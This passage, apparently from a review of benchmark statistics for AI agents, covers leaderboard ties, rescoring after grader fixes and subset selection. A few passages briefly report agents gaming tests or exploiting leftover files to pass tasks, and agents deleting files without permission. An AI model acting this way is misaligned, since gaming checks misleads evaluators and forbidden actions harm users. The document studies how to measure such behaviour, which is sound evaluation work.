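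Removing the tasks on which the leaders agree makes the ranking look clearer without adding information. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that divide the top twenty, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points and three neighbouring pairs swapped places. The differences between neighbours were still not significant, because McNemar's test already excludes tasks on which both agents get the same result.

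New tasks help most if the disagreements they produce mostly favour the same agent. For two agents whose scores differ by two tasks, Liu and colleagues' estimate of about 26,000 tasks falls to about 900 if the disagreements split 60 to 40, or about 1,800 for 80% power. Benchmark designers can look for kinds of work on which agents differ consistently, though they can't choose tasks just because they favour one agent.

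### Benchmarks with clear leaders

Some newer benchmarks with only 80 to 100 tasks separate their top models. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested nine models on 80 simulated scientific systems, such as an ecology with hidden food supplies. The agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes equations for the system. It passes if those equations predict the results of experiments it has not seen, including much longer ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38 and the next model, Muse Spark 1.3, solved 24.

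GPT-6 Astra solved 12 systems that Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved two that GPT-6 Astra failed (p = 0.013, exact McNemar test). The same comparison between Claude Fable 5.1 and third-placed Muse Spark 1.3 was 16 to 2 (p = 0.001). The paper does not correct these p-values for multiple comparisons. Claude Fable 5.1's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 just remains significant even after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs of the nine models (adjusted p = 0.047). GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is not significant after Holm's correction, even if the correction covers only the eight pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. Reruns on 20 of the systems add some support for GPT-6 Astra's first place. It solved 11, 13 and 13 over three runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 9, 8 and 12. No pair among the other seven models differed significantly.

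ExpertCrowd-SWE, with 100 programming tasks, could not separate its top two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 significantly outperformed each of the remaining five models (p < 0.001 after Holm's correction). Its lead over third-placed Claude Fable 5.1 was 20.8 points, with an interval of 16.9 to 25.3. Of the six pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, three had a difference whose interval excluded zero, which gave four tiers.

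Partial credit accounts for some of this separation. If only full solutions counted, the bottom four models would all score between 1% and 4%. With partial credit, their scores range from 32.2% to 40.0%, which is wide enough to separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from the rest. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose tasks that are difficult for current leading models, which leaves more room for strong agents to differ than a benchmark on which they all do well.

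Benchmarks with a few hundred tasks give mixed results. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests 13 models on 413 legal research questions and reports that two of the 12 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking differ significantly, with gaps of 7.3 and 5.3 points. Only the 7.3-point gap remains significant after Holm's correction for 12 tests. The other ten pairs don't differ significantly, even though the top model scores 42.9% and the bottom one 15.5% or less.

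*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gives stronger evidence for its leader. Each of its 280 chains consists of 20 programming requests, and the agent has to build on the code it wrote for the earlier ones. On first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.8% of the chains, Claude Opus 5 completed 60.7% and eight other models completed between 38.2% and 51.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was significantly ahead of all nine other models before correction for multiple comparisons. It completed 38 chains that Claude Opus 5 failed, and failed 21 that Claude Opus 5 completed (p = 0.036). After Holm's correction, that lead is no longer significant, but its leads over the other eight models still are.

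In the same benchmark, some unresolved ranks changed when models were scored on more attempts. Seven models completed between 45.4% and 51.8% of the chains on their first attempts, and only two of the 21 pairs among them differed significantly, without correction for multiple comparisons. Ranking by the average of eight attempts instead moved GPT-6 Astra from a tie for fourth place to third, and GLM-5.3 from seventh to fifth. The top two and bottom three models kept their places.

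### Why the counts differ

The tests separate 60% of pairs of agents on SWE-bench Verified Mini with 48 tasks, but only 9% of pairs in the top thirty on the full benchmark with 500 tasks. The table also includes results from two other benchmarks.

| Agents compared | Tasks | Neighbouring pairs that differ, no Holm correction | All pairs that differ, no correction | All pairs that differ, corrected |
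|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top 30 | 500 | 0 of 29 | 45% | 9% (Holm) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, 34 runs | 48 | – | 63% | 60% (Benjamini-Hochberg), 37% (Bonferroni) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 26 agents | 89 | 1 of 25 | – | 77% (Benjamini-Hochberg) |
| BOBA, 10 models | 280 | 3 of 9 | 58% | 38% (Holm) |

How much of a ranking survives depends most on which agents it includes. HAL's leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified Mini has scores from 6% to at least 68%, so many of its pairs are 30 or more points apart, while the top thirty on the full benchmark span less than 9 points. The number of separable pairs therefore depends on the set of agents as much as on the benchmark, and adding a few weak agents raises it without making the leaders easier to tell apart. To check this on SWE-bench Verified, Dong and colleagues picked ten entries spaced 5.7 points apart, and their test put each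 one in its own tier.

The number of significant differences also depends on the correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method cuts the number of significant pairs in the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified from 194 to 41, while the Benjamini-Hochberg method barely changes the result on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The 77% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the 9% for SWE-bench Verified thus differ partly because the analysts controlled different kinds of error. On BOBA, none of the three neighbouring differences remains significant after Holm's correction, whether it covers all 45 pairs or only the nine neighbouring ones.

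Pairing makes a smaller difference. An unpaired test on BOBA's totals separates 20 pairs of models instead of 26. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* also applies this weaker test to SWE-Milestone and SlopCodeBench, two other coding benchmarks that publish only totals, and finds no significant difference between models ranked next to each other on either. A paired test might find some, so these results don't show that BOBA is better at separating models.

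The meaning of "unresolved" also varies. Kotawala calls a pair of models unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to detect their observed gap with 80% power, which is stricter than asking whether p is below 0.05. By this standard, 11 of 40 pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten of MMLU-Pro were unresolved. Both are question-and-answer tests. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, enough for most neighbouring pairs to pass even the stricter test, although allowing for related questions within subjects raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

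Tiers vary just as much. The next table shows how many entries share the first tier on SWE-bench Verified under different rules.

| Rule for the first tier | Entries in the first tier |
|---|---|
| Not significantly worse than the leader, exact McNemar test, no correction | 8 |
| Overlapping 80% rank intervals | 13 |
| Overlapping 90% rank intervals | 15 |
| Not significantly worse than the leader, exact McNemar test, Holm | 19 |
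| Not significantly worse than the leader, max-T test | 23 |
| Overlapping 95% rank intervals | 24 |
| Overlapping 99% rank intervals | 29 |

The stricter the standard for declaring a difference, the larger the first tier.

### How old are the ranked agents?

Most of the evidence for ties at the top comes from agents that are no longer current. Liu and colleagues downloaded their data in July 2026, but the submissions date from 2023 to 2025. HAL's runs also include 2025 models, such as o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1. Dong and colleagues found that the last flagship model announcement to report a SWE-bench Verified score appeared in April 2026, so the leaderboard's top entries don't show which agents are best in late 2026.

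The ties are fairly recent. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Since March 2025, the top ten have formed one or two tiers.

Current models can tie as well. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite the leaderboard of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks (unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview). On that leaderboard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score between 71.4% and 72.3%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models span 34.8 points. The benchmarks differ in tasks, scaffolds and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference produced the wider range.

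Whether a test can distinguish two current models also depends on the benchmark. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the 3.6-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is too small to tell them apart. On BOBA, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 59 chains that GPT-6 Astra failed, and GPT-6 Astra completed 15 that Claude Opus 5.5 failed. That 15.7-point difference remains significant by a wide margin after Holm's correction.

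## When does a score drop after a fix mean anything?

A fix to a benchmark or an agent can lower the agent's score. The benchmark's maintainers may repair a faulty grader or task, or close a leak or shortcut that let agents pass without doing the work. A developer may change the agent, for example by adding a safeguard against harmful actions, and find that it solves fewer tasks. How much of the drop could be due to chance depends mainly on whether the evaluator rescored the old runs or ran the agent again.

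### Which fixes need new runs?

An evaluator who fixes a grader can use it to rescore old runs if someone saved the agents' outputs. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a method for building agent benchmarks, had not kept its agents' code changes, so it had to rerun the models on 56 tasks to score them in a new way.

Repairs to a task usually require new runs, because agents would have behaved differently on the repaired version. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 proposed for 22 tasks. In one task, the test looked for a control channel at a file path that the instructions did not give. Once the path is added to the instructions, only new runs can show how many agents succeed. In another task, the test accepted programs built with one standard tool but rejected valid programs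 built with a different one. Because this fault is in the grader, old runs can be rescored if their final state still exists.

Shortcuts are an intermediate case. One of the 22 tasks had leftover files that let agents cheat. An evaluator can search the logs for runs that used such files and count them as failures, as Dong and colleagues did with two runs that passed Terminal-Bench tasks by gaming the test. But an agent that copied an answer might have solved the task honestly without the files, and the search may miss some runs that cheated.

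| Fix | Can the evaluator rescore old runs? | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired grader | Yes, if the outputs exist | Only in claims beyond those runs |
| Repaired instructions or environment | No | New runs of the same tasks |
| Closed shortcut | Partly, by failing the runs that used it | New runs, for an honest score |
| New tasks in place of leaked ones | No | New runs and new tasks |
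| Changed agent | No | New runs of the same tasks |

### The same drop, rescored and repeated

Suppose an agent solved 34 of 50 tasks before a fix and 29 after it, a drop of 10 percentage points.

If the evaluator rescored the same 50 runs, five passes might have become failures while no failures became passes. That drop describes those runs and needs no significance test. Chance matters only when generalizing to other tasks of the same kind. An exact McNemar test of whether a changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain gives p = 0.063.

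That p-value is irrelevant if the repair only adds stricter checks. Agents can then lose passes but never gain them, so a single lost pass proves that the old grader was sometimes too lenient. It is more useful to estimate how many passes the new grader would remove on other tasks. With five losses in 50 tasks, the exact 95% interval runs from 3% to 22%.

If the evaluator ran the agent again, the same totals would probably hide more changes, such as eight lost passes and three gained. The p-value is then 0.23. Many of these changes would have happened without any fix. When an unchanged agent attempts the same tasks twice, the expected share of tasks with different results is

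2 · p(1 − p) · (1 − ICC),

where p is the agent's score. With a score of 68% and an ICC of 0.6, this is 17%, or nearly nine tasks in 50, split about equally between losses and gains. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. A 10-point drop is only 1.7 times as large, which is weak evidence of a real change even on these 50 tasks.

If the evaluator had to replace leaked tasks with 50 new ones, they could no longer compare the results task by task. The standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points, as large as the drop, and the new tasks might be harder. Testing agents that could not have seen the leaked tasks would help show whether the new ones are harder, because extra difficulty should lower those agents' scores too.

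### A grading defect worth 29 points

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) rescored 4,320 runs in which four agents served simulated customers on 30 shopping tasks from τ-bench. To pass, an agent had to leave the shop's database in the right state and tell the customer certain facts. τ-bench's grading function computes the right state by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution on it. The function returns a correct verdict but leaves the reference solution's changes in the database.

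τ-bench's own software uses the verdict and never reads the database again, so the defect does not affect its scores. Chen's software did read it again, after each session had ended, and compared the reference solution with itself. An agent that said goodbye without doing anything passed the database check. The error therefore arose in the study's own set-up, from an unsafe function in τ-bench and a second reading that Chen had added.

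Repeating the runs would not have recovered the correct scores, because the company serving the models offered no frozen versions of them. Chen instead replayed each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly and gave the same verdicts on 137 runs that the defect could not have affected, which supported the method. The correction removed 1,244 passes and added none, lowering overall success from 94.3% to 65.5%.

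| Agent | Before | After | Drop, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 points (20.4 to 46.9) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 points (12.8 to 36.3) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 points (13.6 to 34.4) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 points (24.6 to 41.5) |

The drops are exact for these runs. The intervals estimate the drops on other tasks of the same kind, and they are wide because there were only 30 tasks, even though each agent had 1,080 runs. The score fell by 19 points on the median task and by more than 40 on nine tasks.

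The defect may have inflated some agents' scores more than others'. The intervals for the score drops of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus overlap for more than half their length, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a paired comparison is more precise. Chen subtracted one agent's drop from the other's under matching conditions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 9.1 points more, with an interval of 2.5 to 15.7.

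The correction also changed which agents led. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from a meaningless 0.3-point lead to trailing Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points, with an interval of 2.0 to 15.6. Qwen3.7-Plus led Qwen3.8-Max by only 1.2 points, with an interval of −3.5 to 6.0. Because that interval includes zero, the corrected data do not identify a single best agent. These intervals are not adjusted for multiple comparisons.

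The same subtraction works on 50 tasks with one run each. Suppose a repaired grader removes five of agent A's passes and one of agent B's, on a task where A also loses its pass. The two drops then differ on only four tasks, and A is the agent that loses a pass on all four, which gives p = 0.125. Comparing the separate p-values, 0.063 for A and 1 for B, might overstate the evidence that the repair affects A more.

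### Rescoring is a new measurement

Rescoring removes run-to-run luck but can introduce its own errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) rescored public runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, using the benchmark's own command. For four sets of telecom runs, the command misidentified the mode the agents had used and rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools. This error alone lowered scores by 59 to 82 points, and the command still printed a plausible-looking result.

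A simple safeguard is to rescore the runs with the old grader first. If that doesn't reproduce the published scores, the new scores aren't reliable.

Changes to a grader can raise scores as well as lower them. A newer version of τ²-bench changed the pass criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and the models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points. Reporting only the net change would hide how many verdicts changed.

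A repair can also raise a score substantially. On HAL's version of TAU-bench Airline, the grader ran only if a conversation ended in certain ways. Only 51% of runs with HAL's general-purpose scaffold ended in one of those ways, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, grading every run raised the scaffold's score from 30% to 43% and eliminated its 13-point deficit against a scaffold made for the benchmark. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning but left the archived scores unchanged.

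Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Grading every run corrects one error but leaves that shortcut open. Running a do-nothing agent before and after a repair is an easy way to check whether the repair closed this kind of shortcut.

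If the grader is itself a language model, rescoring brings back some randomness. When a grader in *Benchmark Factory* judged the same work twice, the agreement between its two sets of judgments was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A grader from another model family put the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. An evaluator who changes the grading model along with the grading rules can't tell which change caused a drop.

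### Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified grades agents with tests that developers wrote for their own fixes, and some wrong solutions pass them. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write more tests. The model first wrote tests for the code that the official fix affects. It then wrote subtly wrong solutions that still passed, and then tests to catch them. In one Django task, the agent has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test only tried a password that was already text, so 25 solutions without the conversion passed.

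Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing solutions from the top thirty agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

Chance in the agents' runs plays no part in these drops, but their size depends on the new tests. An earlier set of added tests, UTBoost, lowered the same agents' scores by an average of only 0.7 points. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests written by GPT-5 lowered scores by 19.4 points, and tests written by another model, GLM-4.7, lowered them by 15.9. New tests can also reject correct solutions. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, they found 53 with new tests that required incidental details of the official fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If they had instead left out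 the new tests for those 53 tasks, the average drop would have been 11.2 points.

Dong and colleagues applied the same stricter tests to the top thirty agents on the September 2026 leaderboard. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes, and the rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. These differences were larger than chance would explain, so the old tests had inflated some agents' scores more than others'.

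The stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been exactly tied. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. The reversals therefore don't show that the new ranking is more accurate than the old one. The old order of neighbours was so fragile that almost any disturbance of this size would have changed it. The new order is no firmer, since no neighbouring pair differed significantly after the correction.

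After the correction, the first tier under the max-T test shrank from 23 agents to five. Among the 18 agents that left the tier, only one of the 153 pairs differed significantly. Stricter tests can therefore identify a stronger group without ranking the agents inside or below it.

### Removing faulty tasks

If a task is broken and new runs are too expensive, an evaluator can drop the task and recalculate the scores. Wang and colleagues did this after an AI agent searched benchmarks for faulty tasks. The agent read each task and its tests and, for some benchmarks, the logs and results of earlier runs. It classed a fault as major if the task was unsolvable because of it, and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it.

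| Benchmark | Leader's score on all tasks | Without major faults | Without major or minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 79.2% | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.2% | 87.7% | 90.8% |

Removing flagged tasks raised agents' scores by an average of 9.9 points on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 9.6 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Some agents moved by as many as eight places. The top three on SWE-bench Verified kept their positions, and when only tasks with major faults were removed, most other agents there moved by two places or fewer.

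The scores rose because agents had failed most of the flagged tasks. We would expect this if the tasks were impossible, but it would also happen if the auditor looked harder for faults in tasks that agents had failed. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 tasks, and an auditor removes five tasks, four of which the agent failed. The agent's score rises from 60% to 64.4%, whether the removed tasks were broken or merely hard.

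Wang and colleagues considered this objection and found that the auditor had also flagged many tasks that agents passed, so failure was not the only reason for a flag, though it may still have made one more likely. Better support comes from human reviewers, who fully agreed with 23 of the 25 major findings they checked on SWE-bench Verified (92%, exact 95% interval 74% to 99%). They fully agreed with only 63% of minor findings in a sample from 12 benchmarks, which the auditor had examined without logs. The scores without major faults are therefore more credible than the higher ones in the last column.

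An auditor that never sees the results avoids the problem but misses faults that appear only when a task runs. On average, the version without logs flagged a major fault in about half of the tasks where the version with logs had found one.

### Repeating the runs without the fix

When an evaluator has to run the agent again, the new score reflects everything that has changed since the old runs, including any updates to the model or to websites the task uses. One Terminal-Bench task relied on an online protein database that began to return a different letter for part of a protein, and even the reference solution then failed. An agent's score on that task could fall without any change to the agent or the benchmark.

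A control helps show how much of a drop the fix caused. The control is a new run of the old version, on the same tasks and at the same time as the fixed version. Suppose the old version solved 34 tasks originally and 31 in the control run, and the fixed version solves 29. The best estimate of the fix's effect is then a loss of two tasks, rather than the five lost since the original run. The other three have another cause, such as luck in the original run or a change at the provider.

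Chen also reports a separate experiment that lacked a full control. An agent was less likely to get stuck when its instructions, tool descriptions or error messages were translated into Chinese. However, the runs with all-English documents came from an earlier batch, so a change at the provider could explain part of the difference. Chen says that running all the versions in the same period would resolve this.

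A control also shows how many results change without a fix. In earlier work that Liu cites, switching a coding agent's scaffold changed the results on about as many tasks as rerunning it with the same scaffold. Running each version several times reduces this noise. In the 50-task example, five runs of each version would cut the standard deviation of the difference from 5.9 points to 2.6, so a 10-point drop on those tasks would be hard to attribute to luck.

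### Why rerunning only the solved tasks misleads

To save money, a developer might rerun only the 34 tasks that the old version solved, to check that an update hasn't broken anything. Some of those passes were lucky, and luck tends not to repeat. If an unchanged agent has solved a task once, the probability that it will solve the task again is

p + (1 − p) · ICC.

With p = 0.68 and an ICC of 0.6, the agent has an 87% chance of solving a task again after solving it once, so it should solve about 30 of the 34 tasks the second time. A fall from 34 to 29 or 30 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the update had no effect. The same agent would also solve about four of the 16 tasks it failed before, but the developer never reruns those.

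Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Results selected for being unusually high or low tend to be closer to average the next time. It also makes useless changes look effective. A developer who changes a prompt and reruns only the 16 failures will see about four new passes, even if the change did nothing. In medicine, patients often join a trial when their symptoms are at their worst, and many then improve without treatment. Researchers account for this by giving some patients a placebo.

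Developers can do the equivalent by rerunning the old version on the same selected tasks, or they can avoid the selection by rerunning all 50. The same problem affects an evaluator who repeats a benchmark because an agent's score looked suspiciously high, since the new score is likely to be lower even if nothing was wrong. Rescoring avoids the problem because the runs stay the same.

### Updates that make an agent worse

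In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed a series of complaints about the quality of Claude Code, a programming agent, to three changes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's internal tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from a change to the prompt. Having too few tasks could by itself cause such a miss. If two versions of an agent disagree on 12% of tasks, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes about 1,040 tasks with one run each.

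Another of the three faults appeared only in sessions that a user had left idle and then resumed. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would miss that fault no matter how many tasks it included.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes that tests for this kind of regression should have three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third verdict prevents developers from treating a lack of evidence as proof that an update is harmless. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop on one scenario takes about 100 runs. That number applies to an agent whose old success rate is known to be 90%. If the old rate is around 65% and the developer has to estimate it too, the same calculation gives about 400 runs of each version.

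Bhardwaj also compares summaries of how agents behave, such as which tools they use, and reports that this detected changes in 86% of cases where pass-or-fail results detected none. The comparison is a useful early warning, but an agent can change its behaviour without solving fewer tasks. To claim that an update does no harm, a developer needs a non-inferiority test with a margin chosen in advance.

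### When a misbehaviour disappears

The same questions apply to safeguards, but with smaller counts. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a file without permission, on 4 of 50 tasks. The developer adds a safeguard, runs the agent again and sees no forbidden actions. The drop from 8% to 0% is not decisive, because only four tasks changed, which gives p = 0.125.

The exact 95% interval is 2% to 19% for the original rate and 0% to 7% for the new one, so both include 4%, for example. If the true rate had been 4% all along, a run of 50 tasks would have a 14% chance of at least four forbidden actions and a 13% chance of none. Regression to the mean makes an unchanged rate more plausible, because developers tend to add a safeguard just after an unusually bad run.

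With one run per task, the exact test can detect a drop to zero only if the agent misbehaved on at least six tasks without the safeguard. If the safeguard truly reduces the rate from 8% to zero, a benchmark needs about 100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Detecting a reduction from 8% to 2% with the same probability takes about 215 tasks, if the two versions misbehave on different tasks.

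A smaller test is to run both versions many times on only the four tasks where the agent misbehaved. This can only show whether the safeguard works on those tasks. The old version needs new runs too, because the developer picked the tasks for their bad results. If the old version then takes a forbidden action in 20 of 40 new runs and the new version in none of 40, luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If the old version does so in only 2 of 40, most of the original problem went away without the safeguard.

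## Can a chosen subset of tasks stand in for the full benchmark?

Evaluators who test many agents often want to run each one on only part of a benchmark. A well-chosen subset can rank a mix of strong and weak agents in roughly the same order as the full benchmark. It is less reliable for estimating scores and running costs, and it can miss differences between the best agents.

### How evaluators choose the tasks

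The simplest method is a random draw. If an agent scores p on all N tasks and the evaluator draws k of them, the standard error of the subset's score, as an estimate of the full score, is

√(p(1 − p)) · √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))).

The second factor is zero when the subset contains every task. If an agent scores 60% on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, its score on a random 50 of them has a standard error of 6.6 points, so it can easily differ from the full score by 10 points.

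Sampling tasks at random affects comparisons between agents less than it affects their individual scores, because a draw of easy tasks raises every agent's score. Suppose only agent A solves 40 of the 500 tasks and only agent B solves another 20, which puts A ahead by 4 percentage points. On a random subset of 50 tasks, A leads about 74% of the time, B leads 14% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

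Stratified sampling sorts the tasks into groups, for example by difficulty, and draws a fixed share from each. This keeps the sample from having too many easy or hard tasks by chance. If a 500-task benchmark is 40% easy, 40% medium and 20% hard tasks, and an agent solves 90% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones, stratifying a 50-task sample cuts the standard error from 6.5 points to 5.2.

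HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page says the benchmark's tasks were drawn at random, but EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* page says they were carefully selected. According to EvalScope, the 50 tasks match the full set's distribution of performance, test pass rates and difficulty, and need 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB.

Evaluators can also filter tasks by rule. To make SWE-bench Lite, the SWE-bench maintainers removed tasks with descriptions under 40 words, tasks whose official fix changes more than one file, and several other kinds, then sampled 300 from the rest. A Lite score therefore estimates performance on short, self-contained repairs, and formulas for random sampling cannot convert it into an estimate for all of SWE-bench.

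Other methods use the results of earlier agents. One groups tasks that the same agents tended to solve or fail, and picks the most central task in each group, called an anchor point. The evaluator then weights each anchor point by the size of its group (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*). If one task represents ten others, its result counts for all of them, so the method works only if new agents also solve or fail those tasks together.

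### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes each agent by an ability θ and each task by two numbers. In the version that Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao give, the probability that an agent solves a task is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−αθ + β)).

A larger β makes the task harder. A larger α makes the chance of success rise more steeply with ability, so the task separates strong agents from weak ones more sharply. Once earlier results have fixed α and β for every task, a new agent's results on a few tasks give an estimate of its θ, and the formula predicts its results on the rest. For language-model tests, *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) combines such predictions with anchor points.

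One result gives α²p(1 − p) of information about θ, which is largest when p is 50%. For the same α, a task that an agent solves 50% of the time gives about as much information as three tasks that it solves 90% of the time, or 13 that it solves 98% of the time.

Counting pairs of agents gives the same answer without the model. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a task helps to order a pair only if one agent solves it and the other fails. A task that five agents solve separates 25 pairs, one that three or seven solve separates 21, and one that a single agent solves separates nine. A task that all ten solve separates none, which is why the effective number of tasks is so small among leading agents.

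Both arguments have a weakness, because "half the agents" depends on which agents are counted. If α = 1, an average agent with θ = 0 has a 50% chance of solving a task with β = 0, while a leader with θ = 3 has a 95% chance. The leader has a 50% chance on a task with β = 3, which gives more than five times as much information about the leader's ability as the β = 0 task. But the average agent solves the harder task only 5% of the time, so a rule that keeps tasks of medium difficulty for the whole field would probably discard it.

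α also can't be inferred from a pass rate of 50%. If success on a task is a coin flip, about half the agents will solve it, and it will order many pairs of agents at random. Estimating α separately for each task takes results from many agents, which small benchmarks often lack. Two newer methods add other kinds of data. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts how agents will do on programming tasks that nobody has run yet, and *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses the logs of earlier runs.

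### Keeping only the middling tasks

Ndzomga tested a much simpler rule, which is to run new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The test covered eight agent benchmarks, using results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. On seven of the benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%.

Ndzomga tested the rule by choosing tasks based on some agents' results and then using those tasks to rank other agents. The tests included holding out all agents with a particular scaffold and predicting each new agent from those submitted before it. The table shows the average rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between the agents' order on the subset and their order on the full benchmark, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The random subsets had the same number of tasks as the chosen ones, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation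 across 100 random draws.

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Middling tasks | Random tasks | Worst random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.980 | 0.980 ± 0.003 | 0.962 |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 0.946 | 0.938 ± 0.015 | 0.872 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 0.938 | 0.924 ± 0.033 | 0.700 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 0.920 | 0.903 ± 0.026 | 0.695 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 0.944 | 0.860 ± 0.038 | 0.708 |
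| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 0.921 | 0.808 ± 0.062 | 0.543 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.901 | 0.780 ± 0.050 | 0.588 |

The filter beats the average random draw by less than one standard deviation, or not at all, on the first four benchmarks, and by about two standard deviations on the last three. Ndzomga considers random draws too erratic to use because an evaluator makes only one draw and could get a bad one. But the worst draws are extremes from hundreds of trials, and a typical draw on SWE-bench Verified Mini is only slightly worse than the filter.

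Most of the filter's advantage comes from leaving out tasks that hardly any agent solves. Choosing the same number of the easiest tasks worked nearly as well, with an average correlation of 0.894 against 0.910 for the filter, while choosing the hardest gave 0.638. A more elaborate method added tasks one at a time to predict earlier agents' scores as closely as possible. Its correlation was 0.988 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but only 0.612 on Online Mind2Web, because it had fitted quirks of the earlier agents.

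The filter needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, the eighth benchmark, had only four such tasks out of 65, and the correlation fell to 0.736. The filter also needs full runs from about five to ten agents to start with, and closer to 15 for stable results. With only ten agents, a task that 20% of agents would solve in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of falling in the 30–70% band.

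### Does agreeing with the full ranking make a subset right?

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the full score includes the subset's results. Suppose all agents are equally good and their results on 50 tasks are independent. The ranking on a subset of 28 tasks would still have a rank correlation of about 0.73 with the full ranking because of this overlap. If half the agents solve each of the 28 tasks and one in ten solves each of the other 22, the correlation rises to about 0.87, since most of the variation in scores then comes from the subset. The 0.944 on TAU-bench Airline is higher than 0.87, but much closer to it than to zero. Holding out agents, as Ndzomga did, doesn't remove the overlap. Comparing the subset's ranking with the ranking on the discarded tasks, or with new runs, would remove it.

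The full ranking is also a noisy guide to the agents' true order. Even with 48 tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies could not separate 40.1% of the pairs of agents on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The full benchmark may have ordered those pairs by chance, so a subset that reverses their order may be closer to the truth than one that reproduces it. A subset cannot supply the missing evidence either. The exact McNemar test can find a significant difference only if the two agents' results differ on at least six tasks, which on a 21-task subset means a lead of at least 29 percentage points.

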